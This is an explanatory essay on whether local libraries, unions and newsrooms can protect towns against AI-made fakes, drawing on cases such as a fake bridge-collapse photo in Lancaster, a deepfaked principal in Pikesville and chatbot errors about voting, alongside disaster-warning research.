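# Local Civic Institutions as a Defence Against AI-Driven Information Disruption

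## What it means to rely on local institutions

Local civic institutions are the lasting organisations that people in a place use or belong to for shared purposes: libraries, union branches, newsrooms, congregations and neighbourhood groups. Disaster researchers have long studied what these institutions contribute when a flood or an attack cuts people off from their usual sources of help. Some writers on AI policy have recently asked whether local institutions could also protect a community against AI-made fakes, false alerts and sudden job losses.

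Suppose a message goes round a town's WhatsApp groups at noon on a weekday, saying that the high street bank is about to fail and people should take their money out today. By one o'clock, people are queuing at the cash machine and forwarding a recording of what sounds like the branch manager admitting it. The bank's phone line is engaged. Residents have perhaps an hour to decide whether to join the queue, which could itself contribute to the bank's failure.

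Some of this happened in 2019, when a false rumour about the British lender Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp and customers withdrew money although the bank was solvent. Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, attributes the rumour's credibility to a real fall in the bank's share price. The recording is hypothetical and would be a deepfake, meaning audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Seger, who works at the British think tank Demos, also describes an exercise in which experts worked through a larger version of this scenario. In the exercise, hostile states wear down confidence in the banks over time, small but real thefts come to look like evidence of a cover-up, and deepfakes of trusted financial figures help set off a bank run.

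An information disruption is a period in which people cannot readily tell which reports about their situation are true. Fakes, impersonated sources, too many messages, the loss of the channels people normally use, or silence from officials can cause one. Seger writes that before the riots that began in the English town of Southport in 2024, officials were slow to report on an act of violence. Fabricated stories about the attacker's identity spread in the meantime and contributed to violence against Muslims and migrants.

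The claim examined here is that local institutions can keep trustworthy information and joint action going when wider channels fail or fill up with fakes. In the town with the bank, this would mean that enough residents call or visit someone they already know at the newspaper, library or mosque, and get an answer they believe while they can still use it. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from the United States.

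### Informing and coordinating

Relying on local institutions means counting on them to inform and coordinate people. Informing means helping people find out what is true, and coordinating means helping them act together on it. An institution can easily do one without the other.

Suppose the local paper's reporter gets through to the bank's head office by half past one and posts that the rumour is false. A resident who reads the post and believes it may still queue to withdraw her money, because even a sound bank can run short of cash if enough people withdraw at once, and she doesn't know whether her neighbours have read the post. A meeting in a hall would reassure her much more than a post on a website, because she could see her neighbours hearing the same answer.

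Few institutions are equally good at establishing facts and coordinating a response. A newsroom has reporters and contacts but seldom organises anyone. A union branch can call a meeting and agree on a common response, but its officers may know no more about the bank than anyone else.

Informing people also includes answering questions that they can't easily look up. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Civic Knowledge Infrastructure in the Digital Age*, John Irons, the American foundation's head of research, points out that a web search works well for finding out when the farmers' market closes but badly for "Why is no one enforcing the speed limit on main street?" Answering that question takes someone who knows the town. Irons says people find such a person in places like post offices and barber shops, as well as libraries and newspapers, and he thinks the mix of places varies by community.

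The shocks also differ in how much people know about what has happened. False information keeps people from knowing, but they usually do know about an economic loss. When a warehouse automates and lays off four hundred people, nobody in town doubts the layoffs. People still have to find out things such as which jobs will go next and what help the state offers, but they mainly need to coordinate so that they can bargain with the employer, share what they have and press the authorities for support.

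Each shock can make the other worse. Seger argues that in a country where only 43% of people regard the government as trustworthy, pressure on living costs makes people more receptive to stories about hidden financial trouble. Job losses also reduce the union dues, advertising and local taxes that pay for local institutions.

### Resilience, spare capacity and speed

Resilience is a community's ability to keep working through a shock and recover afterwards. *Community Resilience as a Metaphor, Theory, Set of Capacities* (Norris, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) reviews work from psychology, ecology, disaster management and several other fields, and defines resilience as "a process linking a set of adaptive capacities to a positive trajectory" in how well people function and adapt after a disruption. Researchers still quote this definition, for instance in *Exploring disciplinary perspectives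 on community resilience* (2025).

Resilience is the process by which a community uses its resources to return to working order after a shock. A community can be resilient even if it goes through some distress and confusion along the way. Norris and colleagues use "resistance" for the rarer case in which the shock causes no dysfunction at all. If a hundred people queue outside the bank at one o'clock and go home at three, the town has shown resilience, whereas it would have shown resistance if nobody had queued.

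"Community Resilience as a Metaphor, Theory, Set of Capacities, and Strategy for Disaster Readiness" groups a community's resources into economic development, social capital, information and communication, and community competence. These resources help in a crisis only if they are robust (the shock does not wear them down), redundant (something else can replace them) or rapid (people can get at them quickly).

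Redundancy, or spare capacity, matters a great deal when the shock is a fake. If everyone in town trusts one source, a forger needs to imitate only that source. Norris and colleagues note more generally that hubs, the heavily connected members that link one network to another, are efficient, but the whole system can fail if something compromises a hub. A second reporter, or a librarian with time to take calls, provides redundancy but looks like waste in an ordinary year's budget.

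Speed matters because information has to arrive before people decide what to do. A bank run can be over in an afternoon, so a correction in Thursday's paper does not help people who queued on Tuesday. Speed can sometimes make up for a lack of backups. When the attack of 11 September 2001 destroyed New York's Emergency Operations Center, its staff had no duplicate building or equipment, but they found other resources quickly enough to keep working. Norris and colleagues, who take this case from earlier research, speculate that a resource may need only one of the three qualities, but call that an empirical question. Speed seems less able to make up for a lack of backups when the problem is false reports. A source that answers quickly is no help if the voice on the phone is an imitation and the only way to find out is to ask somebody else.

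Contact between organisations also matters. Norris and colleagues cite a study of a disaster response network in the American Midwest that found "isolates", organisations that had essential services but did not interact with the rest of the network. For example, a library would be an isolate if the emergency manager did not have its phone number.

Norris and colleagues developed their theory for disasters with a sudden start and a definite end. They left out epidemics, wars and chronic hazards because those unfold differently, although they thought much of the theory would still apply. It fits a fake evacuation order well, but fits less well when fakes continue for years or a region slowly loses its office jobs.

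Norris and colleagues also warn that a shock can damage the resources that should absorb it. In research near the border between Israel and Lebanon, people in the community that had lived longest under the highest threat rated it as less resilient than people in three other communities rated theirs. Norris and colleagues acknowledge that these are perceptions, but the worry applies to a union branch that loses half its members in the layoffs it is supposed to contest.

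### Social capital and social infrastructure

Social capital is the relationships and trust that people can draw on. Researchers usually divide it by whom the ties connect:

- Bonding ties join similar people. The neighbour who keeps your spare key is one.
- Bridging ties join different groups, as when parents from opposite ends of town get to know each other beside a school football pitch.
- Linking ties join residents to those in authority. A tenant who can ring the housing officer by name, and expects an answer, has one.

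In the bank scare, bonding ties would spread the message quickly whether or not it was true. Someone with a linking tie could reach the real branch manager, and bridging ties would carry the manager's denial to groups that do not read the same paper or attend the same church.

Whether local ties do good depends on how people use them. Aldrich (2018) describes a Vietnamese-American community in New Orleans that used its close bonds to look after its own members. Other communities in the area used their links to officials to keep out "public bads", facilities that a region needs but nobody wants nearby, and so slowed recovery elsewhere.

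People need places to form social ties. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg uses the term social infrastructure for the physical places and organisations that shape how people interact. American Libraries' *Newsmaker* (2018) lists shops and cafés, parks, beaches, playgrounds and, above all, libraries as his examples. A reading room is part of this infrastructure, and the trust that forms there between a librarian and a retired man who comes in every morning for the newspaper is social capital.

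In an interview, *We Are All Welcome in Libraries* (Dowling, 2019), Klinenberg said that good places make pleasant, repeated encounters more likely, and that if these happen often enough, some grow into relationships and occasionally into a community. He thinks libraries already serve as resilience centres, and would do so better with back-up generators and with mesh networks, which can keep people connected when the main internet service is down. He also described walking his daughter to their New York branch one Sunday to show her what it offered for free, and finding the gate locked because the library system could not afford to open.

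Klinenberg's best-known evidence comes from two adjoining, demographically similar Chicago neighbourhoods that had very different death rates in the 1995 heat wave. 99% Invisible's *Palaces for the People* attributes the difference to the shops, libraries and well-kept pavements that drew people out of their homes in the neighbourhood with the lower rate. A comparison of two neighbourhoods cannot prove that explanation, and what protects people in a heat wave may not protect them from a hoax.

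### How the idea entered AI policy

One source of the idea was work on epistemic security, which is how well a society protects the ways it produces, shares and judges reliable information. In October 2020 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published *Tackling threats to informed decision making in democratic societies* with the Alan Turing Institute in London. They argued that a democracy that cannot establish what is going on cannot organise a response to a pandemic or to climate change. Their seven recommendations concerned making falsehoods harder to spread, helping people to spot trustworthy sources, monitoring for attacks, and building networks of experts, but did not mention libraries, unions or local papers.

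The other route was work on adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of building AI systems. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its GPT-3 model in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build capable systems, controlling what developers make and release becomes less practical, so Bernardi and colleagues want society to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread.

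They see three ways to intervene. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. For the fake bank manager, avoidance might be a criminal penalty for the forger. Defence would be residents checking the recording before they believe it, and remedy would be helping people get through the week if the cash machines run out of money. Local institutions have most to offer in defence, where they can inform residents, and in remedy, where they can coordinate the response.

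Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to adapt by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. They also warn that a major disruption to the labour market could bring instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. But they write mainly for governments, companies, academics and non-profit organisations at national scale. In their recommendations, the role of journalists and educators is to teach the public about AI.

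Later work has moved towards measurement and, in Britain, towards local news. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) sets out how one could measure a society's resilience to advanced AI, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and to companies' contributions. Demos (2025) urged the British government to use media policy to support the domestic supply of democratically important information.

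The bank-run exercise comes from the follow-up report by Seger, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026). Demos and a Turing Institute centre brought together 30 experts in September 2025 to map four imagined crises and look for places to intervene. Seven areas came up in all four, and the revival of local and regional news is first on the list. This is a real change from 2020, but the list rests on expert judgement about imagined crises, and the exercise did not test whether a local paper can calm an actual crisis.

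Waldman (2026), in *Community News Is the Key*, estimates that the United States needs about 25,000 more local reporters. Waldman founded and runs an organisation that campaigns for this, but acknowledges that sending people to school board meetings may seem "a solution not quite up to the challenge".

### The main doubts

Many people will reasonably share that reaction. The institutions may be too weak, since Waldman's own case begins from the loss of about three quarters of America's local journalists since 2002. A weekly paper or a library that shuts at five may be too slow to counter a message that can reach every phone in town within minutes. The people in these institutions also pass on rumours like anyone else. The Metro Bank scare spread by private messaging, presumably mostly between people who knew and trusted each other, and the 2020 report listed insular communities that reject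 unwelcome information among its main threats. The danger may also be exaggerated. The collapse of Britain's banks was a workshop exercise, and Seger attributes neither the Metro Bank rumour nor the Southport falsehoods to AI. *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023), a paper on global catastrophic risks (GCR), offers an answer to this last doubt that does not depend on things being dire now or getting much worse. On this account, the level of epistemic security that a society needs to handle the crises it faces is rising, so a town's sources could be as good as they were twenty years ago and still fall short.

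## How AI-made fakes reach a town

People in several towns have had to deal with fakes made with the help of AI, though the Metro Bank scare did not involve any. Some depict an event that never happened, such as a bridge collapse. Others impersonate someone the whole town knows or pose as a local newspaper. Some falsehoods are not aimed at any particular town, as when one template produces false storm warnings for any American state, or a chatbot gives a resident the wrong voter registration deadline. How much a local institution can do depends largely on who can check the falsehood and how long that takes.

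### The bridge in Lancaster

At 11.23 p.m. on Wednesday 3 December 2025, a small magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north Lancashire in England. Residents rang the emergency services to report an explosion. Fire crews got their first call-out ten minutes later, and the police sent up a helicopter to look for damage, but nobody reported any.

A picture on social media appeared to show part of Lancaster's Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge, in rubble. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of it at 12.30 a.m. and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025). The engineers found the bridge intact. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) reports that the line was open again by 2 a.m.

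The picture reached the railway about an hour after the tremor, and disproving it took roughly another hour and a half. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* reports that the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services, and Futurism reports that it affected trains as far north as Scotland. A BBC reporter also photographed the bridge standing, so the public could see what the engineers had seen. *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*, an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, reports that a chatbot's analysis also suggested the picture was fake.

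Nobody has publicly established who made the picture. Two weeks after the tremor, *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, reported that the picture's origin was unverified, that the use of AI was suspected, and that no formal investigation had begun.

Accounts differ on whether the hoax fooled Network Rail. Futurism wrote that officials took the picture at face value. But Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told Parliament that Network Rail treated it like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). It stopped the trains and sent staff out, and meanwhile checked the report against information from drivers, cameras and sensors on the bridge. If he is right, the hoax worked without convincing anybody, because a railway operator has to act on even a small chance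 that a bridge has collapsed. A forger can exploit that duty at almost no cost.

A claim that a bridge has been damaged is easy to check because anyone nearby can go and look. In Queensland, Australia, a Facebook user posted a picture of a bridge near Maryborough with its road deck hanging in the river after an earthquake, and days later announced that the bridge had been "fully restored". AAP, an Australian news agency, compared the picture with the local council's public webcam, which showed the same bridge undamaged.

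Fakes are harder to check from a distance. After floods in Nepal in August 2026, an AI-made video of a collapsing bridge circulated abroad. Lead Stories, an American fact-checking outlet, had to rely on an online detection tool and visual glitches in the clip (*Fact Check*, 2026).

All of these fakes followed a real disaster, as did the AI-generated portraits in Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026), which supposedly showed two officers who had died on a road near Middlesbrough, in north-east England, two days earlier. A real event makes people look for pictures and makes a false one plausible. In Lancaster, for example, people were already wondering what the tremor had broken.

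### The principal in Pikesville

Residents can't check whether a voice recording is real by driving somewhere to look. Pikesville is a suburb of Baltimore, in the US state of Maryland, with large Black and Jewish populations. In December 2023 Eric Eiswert, the principal of its high school, opened an inquiry into $1,916 that the athletics director, Dazhon Darien, had authorised for a coach who never did the job. Eiswert had also told Darien that the school might not renew his contract. According to police documents described in Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI*, Darien retaliated by using AI to imitate Eiswert's voice.

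It took very few people to start spreading the recording. Three teachers, including Darien, received it by email one evening in mid-January 2024, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation that followed the case throughout. Another of the three told police she had forwarded it to a pupil she knew would spread it quickly, and had also sent it to the media and the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Police did not charge her.

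The next day, Wednesday 17 January, a popular local Instagram account posted it. The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that within hours one copy was approaching two million views, about sixty times the population of Pikesville.

The voice insulted Black pupils and Jewish residents, named members of staff and used school jargon. Alfie Malone, a part-time postman and podcaster in Baltimore, wanted to be sure the clip was real before he shared it, so he compared it with genuine recordings of Eiswert. They sounded the same, and he shared it. His check was sensible, but it could not expose a fake made to match those recordings, and most people cannot reliably tell a fake voice from a real one.

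Kristen Griffith, an education reporter at The Banner, did a better check by asking Eiswert's union for his side of the story. Billy Burke, head of the Council of Administrative and Supervisory Employees, told her that the principal had not said these things and that the union believed the recording was AI-generated. He pointed out that it contained no other voices. The Banner opened its first report with the denial, so it had published a correct account of the clip almost from the start.

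Griffith's readers thought the talk of AI was an excuse, and the report brought on a backlash. The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said she could not confirm the recording was real, but in the same message called the statements in it "deeply disturbing". The president of the county's NAACP chapter was "disappointed but not surprised", and said the chapter would call for Eiswert to go if an investigation found he had said the words. Burke remained the only official to suggest publicly that the clip was a fake. Eiswert's former colleagues defended him, but many current and former pupils believed he had said it, so knowing him was not enough to settle whether the clip was real.

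Meanwhile, the school's front desk took so many angry calls that parents struggled to get through about routine matters. Some teachers thought the recording was genuine and feared that someone had hidden microphones in the building, and one person took sensitive calls in a parked car. Eiswert went on leave. Burke told the school board that the principal needed police at his home because people were threatening him and his family.

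In March forensic experts told The Banner that the evidence of AI was overwhelming, though they could not be completely sure. They pointed to the clip's flat tone, unusually clean background and lack of consistent breathing. On 25 April, fourteen weeks after the clip went online, the county's police chief announced "conclusive evidence" that it was not authentic, and police arrested Darien at the airport. One of the professors the police consulted found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had added background noise afterwards for realism.

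A year later Darien entered an Alford plea, in which a defendant concedes that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The court sentenced him to four months for disturbing school operations (The Washington Times, 2025). Eiswert, who now runs a different school, sued the school system, alleging that it had refused to correct the record, and The Banner reported that they settled. The former assistant principal named in the recording has filed her own lawsuit. According to The Banner, she claims that references to the clip are still the top search results for her name and that she is afraid of having her voice recorded.

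When a BBC reporter visited Pikesville in August 2024, a woman who lived opposite the school talked about the clip for several minutes as though it were real. Her husband reminded her from the car that it was a fake. She agreed that she had found that out later, but said she was still angry. Malone had spoken that same day to a friend who had never heard that the clip was AI-made. These few interviews cannot establish how many residents still believe it, but they suggest that the correction never reached some people, and that others accepted it but stayed angry because the recording matched what they already thought people like the principal said in private. Malone said the recording brought back slurs he had heard at school and at work.

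This case complicates the idea that local institutions can protect a town. Within days, a union and a newsroom did what advocates of such institutions would hope. But the union's job is to defend its members, so people who suspected the member gave little weight to what it said. The newsroom could report the denial but could not yet prove it. The school system might have had more authority with parents, but it condemned the words before it knew who had spoken them.

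### The liar's dividend

Those who doubted Eiswert had a reason. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told The Banner at the time that he had seen chief executives and public officials use AI as a scapegoat when they denied comments attributed to them. Once people know that fakes are common, a person can more easily dismiss true evidence as fake, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend.

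Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling a true story false, in five online survey experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. They showed each participant a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement calling the story false and misleading. One version of the statement stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to rally. The researchers asked whether participants would vote for the politician, donate to them, or defend them against critics.

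When participants read about the scandal, the "nobody can know" version raised support by 0.19 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.24 in an exact repeat, enough to move someone from the middle of the range past about eight or nine in every hundred other people. The version that attacked opponents worked nearly as well. Williamson writes in *Brief 85* that crying "fake news" kept more support than apologising or staying silent. When participants watched the scandal on video, however, the "nobody can know" version did not raise support, and the version that attacked opponents helped in only one of two experiments. In a further test, a fact-check could wipe out the politician's gain.

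The finding about video may no longer hold. The last of these experiments ran in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-made video. Viewers who have since seen many may be more willing to believe that a real video is fake. The experiments also concerned politicians rather than head teachers, and did not test audio recordings.

The Pikesville principal was telling the truth when he said that the recording was AI-made, but a guilty principal would have said the same thing, so his denial alone gave listeners little reason to change their minds. They needed evidence that a guilty man could not have produced, which took the experts about two months to provide. Residents who learn to watch for false denials will also disbelieve some true ones, unless someone they trust can test a recording within a day or two.

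### Imitation newspapers

People can also imitate the newsroom that would do the checking. They set up websites with names that suggest a local paper, which Americans call "pink slime" after a cheap filler for minced beef. The owners fill these sites with routine stories that software assembles from public data or rewrites from other outlets, and publish partisan or false stories among them. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 1,265 such sites in the United States, compared with 1,213 surviving daily newspapers. The total includes both American networks that do not disclose their partisan backing and sites run from Russia. Many of the American sites predate today's AI tools.

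In September 2024 a site posing as KBSF, a San Francisco television station that does not exist, published a story claiming that Kamala Harris, then running for president, had injured a girl in a hit-and-run years before. About two weeks later, Microsoft's analysts traced the story to a Russian group and reported that an actor had played the victim on video. An editor in San Francisco could have confirmed in minutes that the city had no such station. But the story used the look of local news to reach voters across the country, most of whom had no way of knowing which stations San Francisco has.

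The number of sites is a poor guide to their influence. In 2023, Ryan Moore and colleagues analysed browsing records from around the 2020 election and found that only a small minority of American adults visited any pink-slime site. Those records predate the chatbots that made such sites much cheaper to fill, and they measure visits rather than belief. A story that few people read on its original site can still do harm if someone posts a screenshot of it in a busy Facebook group.

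### Storms for every state

Other fakes name a place but show little thought about it. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a series of Facebook posts that appeared to be severe weather alerts for individual American states. Each had an AI-generated map with a dramatic radar image, a list of the state's main cities and a warning of flash floods, fallen trees or power cuts. The Indiana map showed what looked like a hurricane. A Florida post warned of a storm when forecasters expected no hurricane there, and a Texas post called its storm the "Texas Express".

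The makers reuse the same post, changing only the state, cities and hashtags, so each new version takes almost no work. Lead Stories thinks the aim is to go viral. The posts give no arrival date for the storm, so they always seem urgent, and they leave out the neighbouring states that any real storm would have to cross. Readers who know to look for these omissions can easily spot them. The posts even include advice to follow local weather updates, which would expose the hoax.

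One false alert of this sort probably does little damage. The greater worry is that people who have seen ten of them may scroll past a real warning, although this is conjecture and Lead Stories does not measure it. It also isn't obvious who should correct the false alerts. A local reporter has reason to look into a post about a bridge in their town, but no particular reporter has the same reason to check a post about "Indiana".

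### Wrong answers about voting

Some false local information comes from chatbot mistakes rather than deliberate forgery. On 2 November 2026, the day before the American midterm elections, the broadcaster NPR reported on a test by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The testers put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics collected in October were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

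Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a resident who relied on them could have been unable to vote. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

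A larger study found the same weakness in June. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models the kinds of question that voters in ten states ask, and compared the replies with official sources. They judged 29% of the English answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. About 12% could have seriously misled someone, and two answers from Meta's model gave the wrong date for election day. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish.

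These estimates are probably high for the country as a whole, since de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also asked each question only once, and models' answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Chatbots seem to be getting better at answering election questions. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers rated about half of the 2024 models' answers inaccurate. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, reports that accuracy is improving, though many answers were still incomplete. But results depend heavily on the questions and on how strictly researchers mark the answers. In May 2026, the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers from four leading chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots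 Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

De la Fuente and colleagues also asked the models leading questions built on well-known false claims, such as tampering with voting machines. All six models refuted these claims at high rates, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. The models were weaker on ordinary procedure, which varies by state and often by county, and changes between elections.

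A county election clerk is likely to know the answers that chatbots get wrong, but has no way of knowing when a resident has received a wrong answer. The clip of the principal was public, so a reporter could hear it and ring the union. A chatbot's mistake reaches only one person, and nobody else in town can correct it unless that person asks.

### How much AI adds to the problem

In 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. One of the fears they addressed is that AI will produce far more false material. They replied that there was already more of it than anyone could read, but that most people see little of it, while a small group reads a great deal because its members want to. In their view, demand limits misinformation, so extra supply changes little.

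Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that forgers could already edit photographs well and often don't bother, because an old picture with a false caption works well enough. The more convincing fakes that people fear from AI may therefore add little. They also thought the evidence that tailored messages persuade people much better was thin. Tailored falsehoods, another common worry, still need followers or an advertising budget to reach their readers, and AI does not supply either.

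Recent hoaxes in British towns support much of this. In February 2025, Facebook posts claimed that a woman had been found stabbed by a canal in Bradford, and another by a canal in Honiton. Full Fact's *Facebook hoax posts share old photos* (2025) traced one picture to a car accident in South Australia in 2017 and the other to a hospital patient in Los Angeles. That May, local Facebook groups across the country carried an appeal for a missing fifteen-year-old named Meghan Roberts. Full Fact's *Online appeals for ‘missing’ daughter called Meghan Roberts are hoaxes* found that the photograph showed a young woman with a different name, who had gone missing in the United States and later turned up safe. The hoaxers changed the place name, as in the weather posts, and used real photographs. They needed access to local groups whose members would share an appeal without checking it.

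AI can also help expose falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots debunked the propaganda about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine.

Even Pikesville partly fits the argument, because the recording's spread depended on distribution and demand. A teacher sent it to the right pupil, an Instagram account already had a large local audience, and many listeners found the words believable. But Darien needed a particular man's voice saying particular things, and it is hard to see how he could have managed that with an old photograph. The Banner reported that a $5-a-month tool could at the time imitate someone's voice from one minute of recorded speech. Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at the University of California,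 Berkeley, who examined the clip for the police, told NPR he was struck that the victim was "just some guy trying to get through his day."

Skilled forgers have long had reasons to imitate presidents and film stars, but hardly anyone would have made the same effort to fake a suburban head teacher. Such a fake now takes little effort. Supply probably limited fakes of people known only in one town, and AI has removed much of that limit.

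The argument about demand also relies on the assumption that a falsehood does harm by persuading many people. In the Lancaster case, the trains stopped because one control room took the picture seriously. They would still have stopped if most people in the north of England had ignored the picture or never seen it. A false message to a school office could likewise lead staff to send the children home, even if nobody else believed it.

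Since 2023, AI has also become a way of distributing information. De la Fuente and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, and that 60% read AI-written summaries of search results. An error in one of those summaries reaches people who have just asked about the subject, so nobody has to spread it.

Simon, Altay and Mercier still seem largely right about mass persuasion, but less right about fakes aimed at one person or one local decision. Local fakes also differ from national ones in how people can check them. A false claim about a presidential candidate attracts fact-checkers across the country, and the rebuttal soon reaches chatbots. A false claim about a principal may have only one reporter looking into it, or none. But people can often check a local claim themselves by visiting a place or ringing someone. That helped a great deal with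 the bridge, and much less with the principal, whom people could ask but did not believe.

It is much less clear how often any of this happens. Lancaster and Pikesville made international news partly because they were unusual, and that coverage is why they are well documented. The prosecutor in Darien's case said it was the first of its kind in his district and one of the first his office could find in the country. A fake would leave no record if it stopped spreading within an afternoon because a librarian recognised the street, or if it led to a caretaker losing his job in a town with no reporter.

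## How people decide what to believe in a disaster

Alfie Malone compared the Pikesville recording with real ones before he shared it, and Network Rail sent engineers to look at the bridge in Lancaster before reopening it. Disaster researchers have studied this kind of checking since the 1950s, mostly among people facing floods, storms and industrial accidents. They have found that most people look for more information before they obey or dismiss a warning, and that much of it comes from people they know.

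### From warning to action

Suppose a council sends a text message at four o'clock saying the river will flood Mill Lane by seven. A retired couple live at number 12. Several things have to happen before they leave, and the warning can fail at each step.

A couple warned that a river will flood first have to receive the warning. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a tornado warning in Saragosa, Texas, that went out on an English-language radio station while much of the town was listening to stations in Spanish. The couple then have to understand the warning, and one of them may picture a wall of water while the other pictures a wet doorstep. They also have to believe it and judge that it applies to them, since they may accept that the river will flood but think their house stands too high to be affected. They will probably try to confirm the warning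 by ringing their daughter or checking whether the neighbours are packing the car. They act only after all this, and searching for a missing cat can still delay them.

People look for confirmation at every stage of a decision, and each new piece of information can send them back to an earlier stage. Lindell and Perry, two American hazard researchers, built their model to allow for this. It starts with what people see, hear or smell for themselves, what they notice others doing, and the warnings they receive. People use this information to judge the threat, the ways they could protect themselves, and the other parties involved, including who is knowledgeable and who can be trusted.

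People then ask themselves several questions. Is there a real threat? Do I need to protect myself? What could I do, and which option is best? Do I have to do it now? Anyone who can't answer with a clear yes or no stops to look for information, and then has to work out what they need to know, who could tell them and how to reach that person.

Few people go through every step. Lindell and Perry note that an extremely credible source may get people to leave at once without explaining why. A forger who imitates the fire chief's voice well might get the same obedience.

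Past emergencies suggest that the most effective warnings specify the place, the time, the danger and what to do. They agree with one another, and officials repeat them through several channels because no single source is credible to everyone. The fake storm alerts for American states gave no arrival date, so they fell short of this standard, but a slightly more careful forger could meet most of it. Older research found little evidence that one false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. This is mildly reassuring about fake alerts, but the false alarms studied were mostly honest mistakes that officials could explain afterwards.

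### Milling

Milling is the time people spend after a warning seeking confirmation from others before they act. It is the main reason phone lines jam after an emergency announcement, as people ring friends and relatives to ask what they make of the news and what they are going to do. According to Lindell and Perry, people typically try a different source through a different channel. Someone who heard the warning on the radio, for example, might telephone a neighbour. If the emergency services are too busy to answer, people have to rely on the news media and one another.

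Milling, or checking a warning before acting on it, takes time, but people who manage to confirm a warning are more likely to follow its advice. When a message is vague or two sources disagree, people can keep searching and thinking until it is too late to get away. They also search for longer when they believe they have time to spare, which is risky because a flood may arrive earlier than forecast.

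The American sociologist Dennis Mileti, who spent his career studying warnings, thought new technology had not changed the basic process. "People still need to hear, believe and confirm information," he told Government Technology, adding that social media speeds this up.

Someone who wants to deceive a town can fake the confirmation as well as the original message. A resident who sees an evacuation order on Facebook may check a second source, as people normally do, and find the order on what looks like the local paper's website. The same person may run both. Her neighbours can add to the false confirmation without any help from the forger. If three of them tell her the dam has burst because they saw the same post, they are all repeating one report. Once one of them starts loading the car, others in the street may take that as further evidence that the order is real.

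A fake can also keep people at home when they ought to leave. A false all-clear or a dozen contradictory posts might do this, since people search longer for information when messages conflict. These dangers follow from the model, but the research behind it was mostly about honest warnings of real hazards and doesn't show how often a forger could cause them.

### Rumour and panic

When official news falls short, people try to work out for themselves what is going on. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani saw this happen in the camps where the United States government interned him and other Japanese Americans during the Second World War. His book *Improvised News* (1966) describes rumour as a way for people in an unclear situation to reach an explanation by pooling what they know. One person brings a report, another interprets it, and somebody else doubts it. Rumours multiply when people want more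 news than the usual channels supply.

On this account, people who pass on a rumour are trying to work out what is happening from poor information, and are not necessarily gullible or malicious. Whether they get it right depends on what they can check and whether the group listens to its doubters. It also follows that officials who say nothing until they are certain leave others to supply an explanation, as happened before the riots in Southport.

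Amber Silver, who studies disaster communication at the University at Albany, gives a similar explanation in Bittle (2026), *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*. People caught in a disaster urgently need facts and have almost no way to get them. After the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, social media users claimed that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs American disaster aid, would seize the homes of anyone who applied for help. The claim was false, but Bittle notes that it stirred memories of colonisation among people with strong Indigenous ties to the island.

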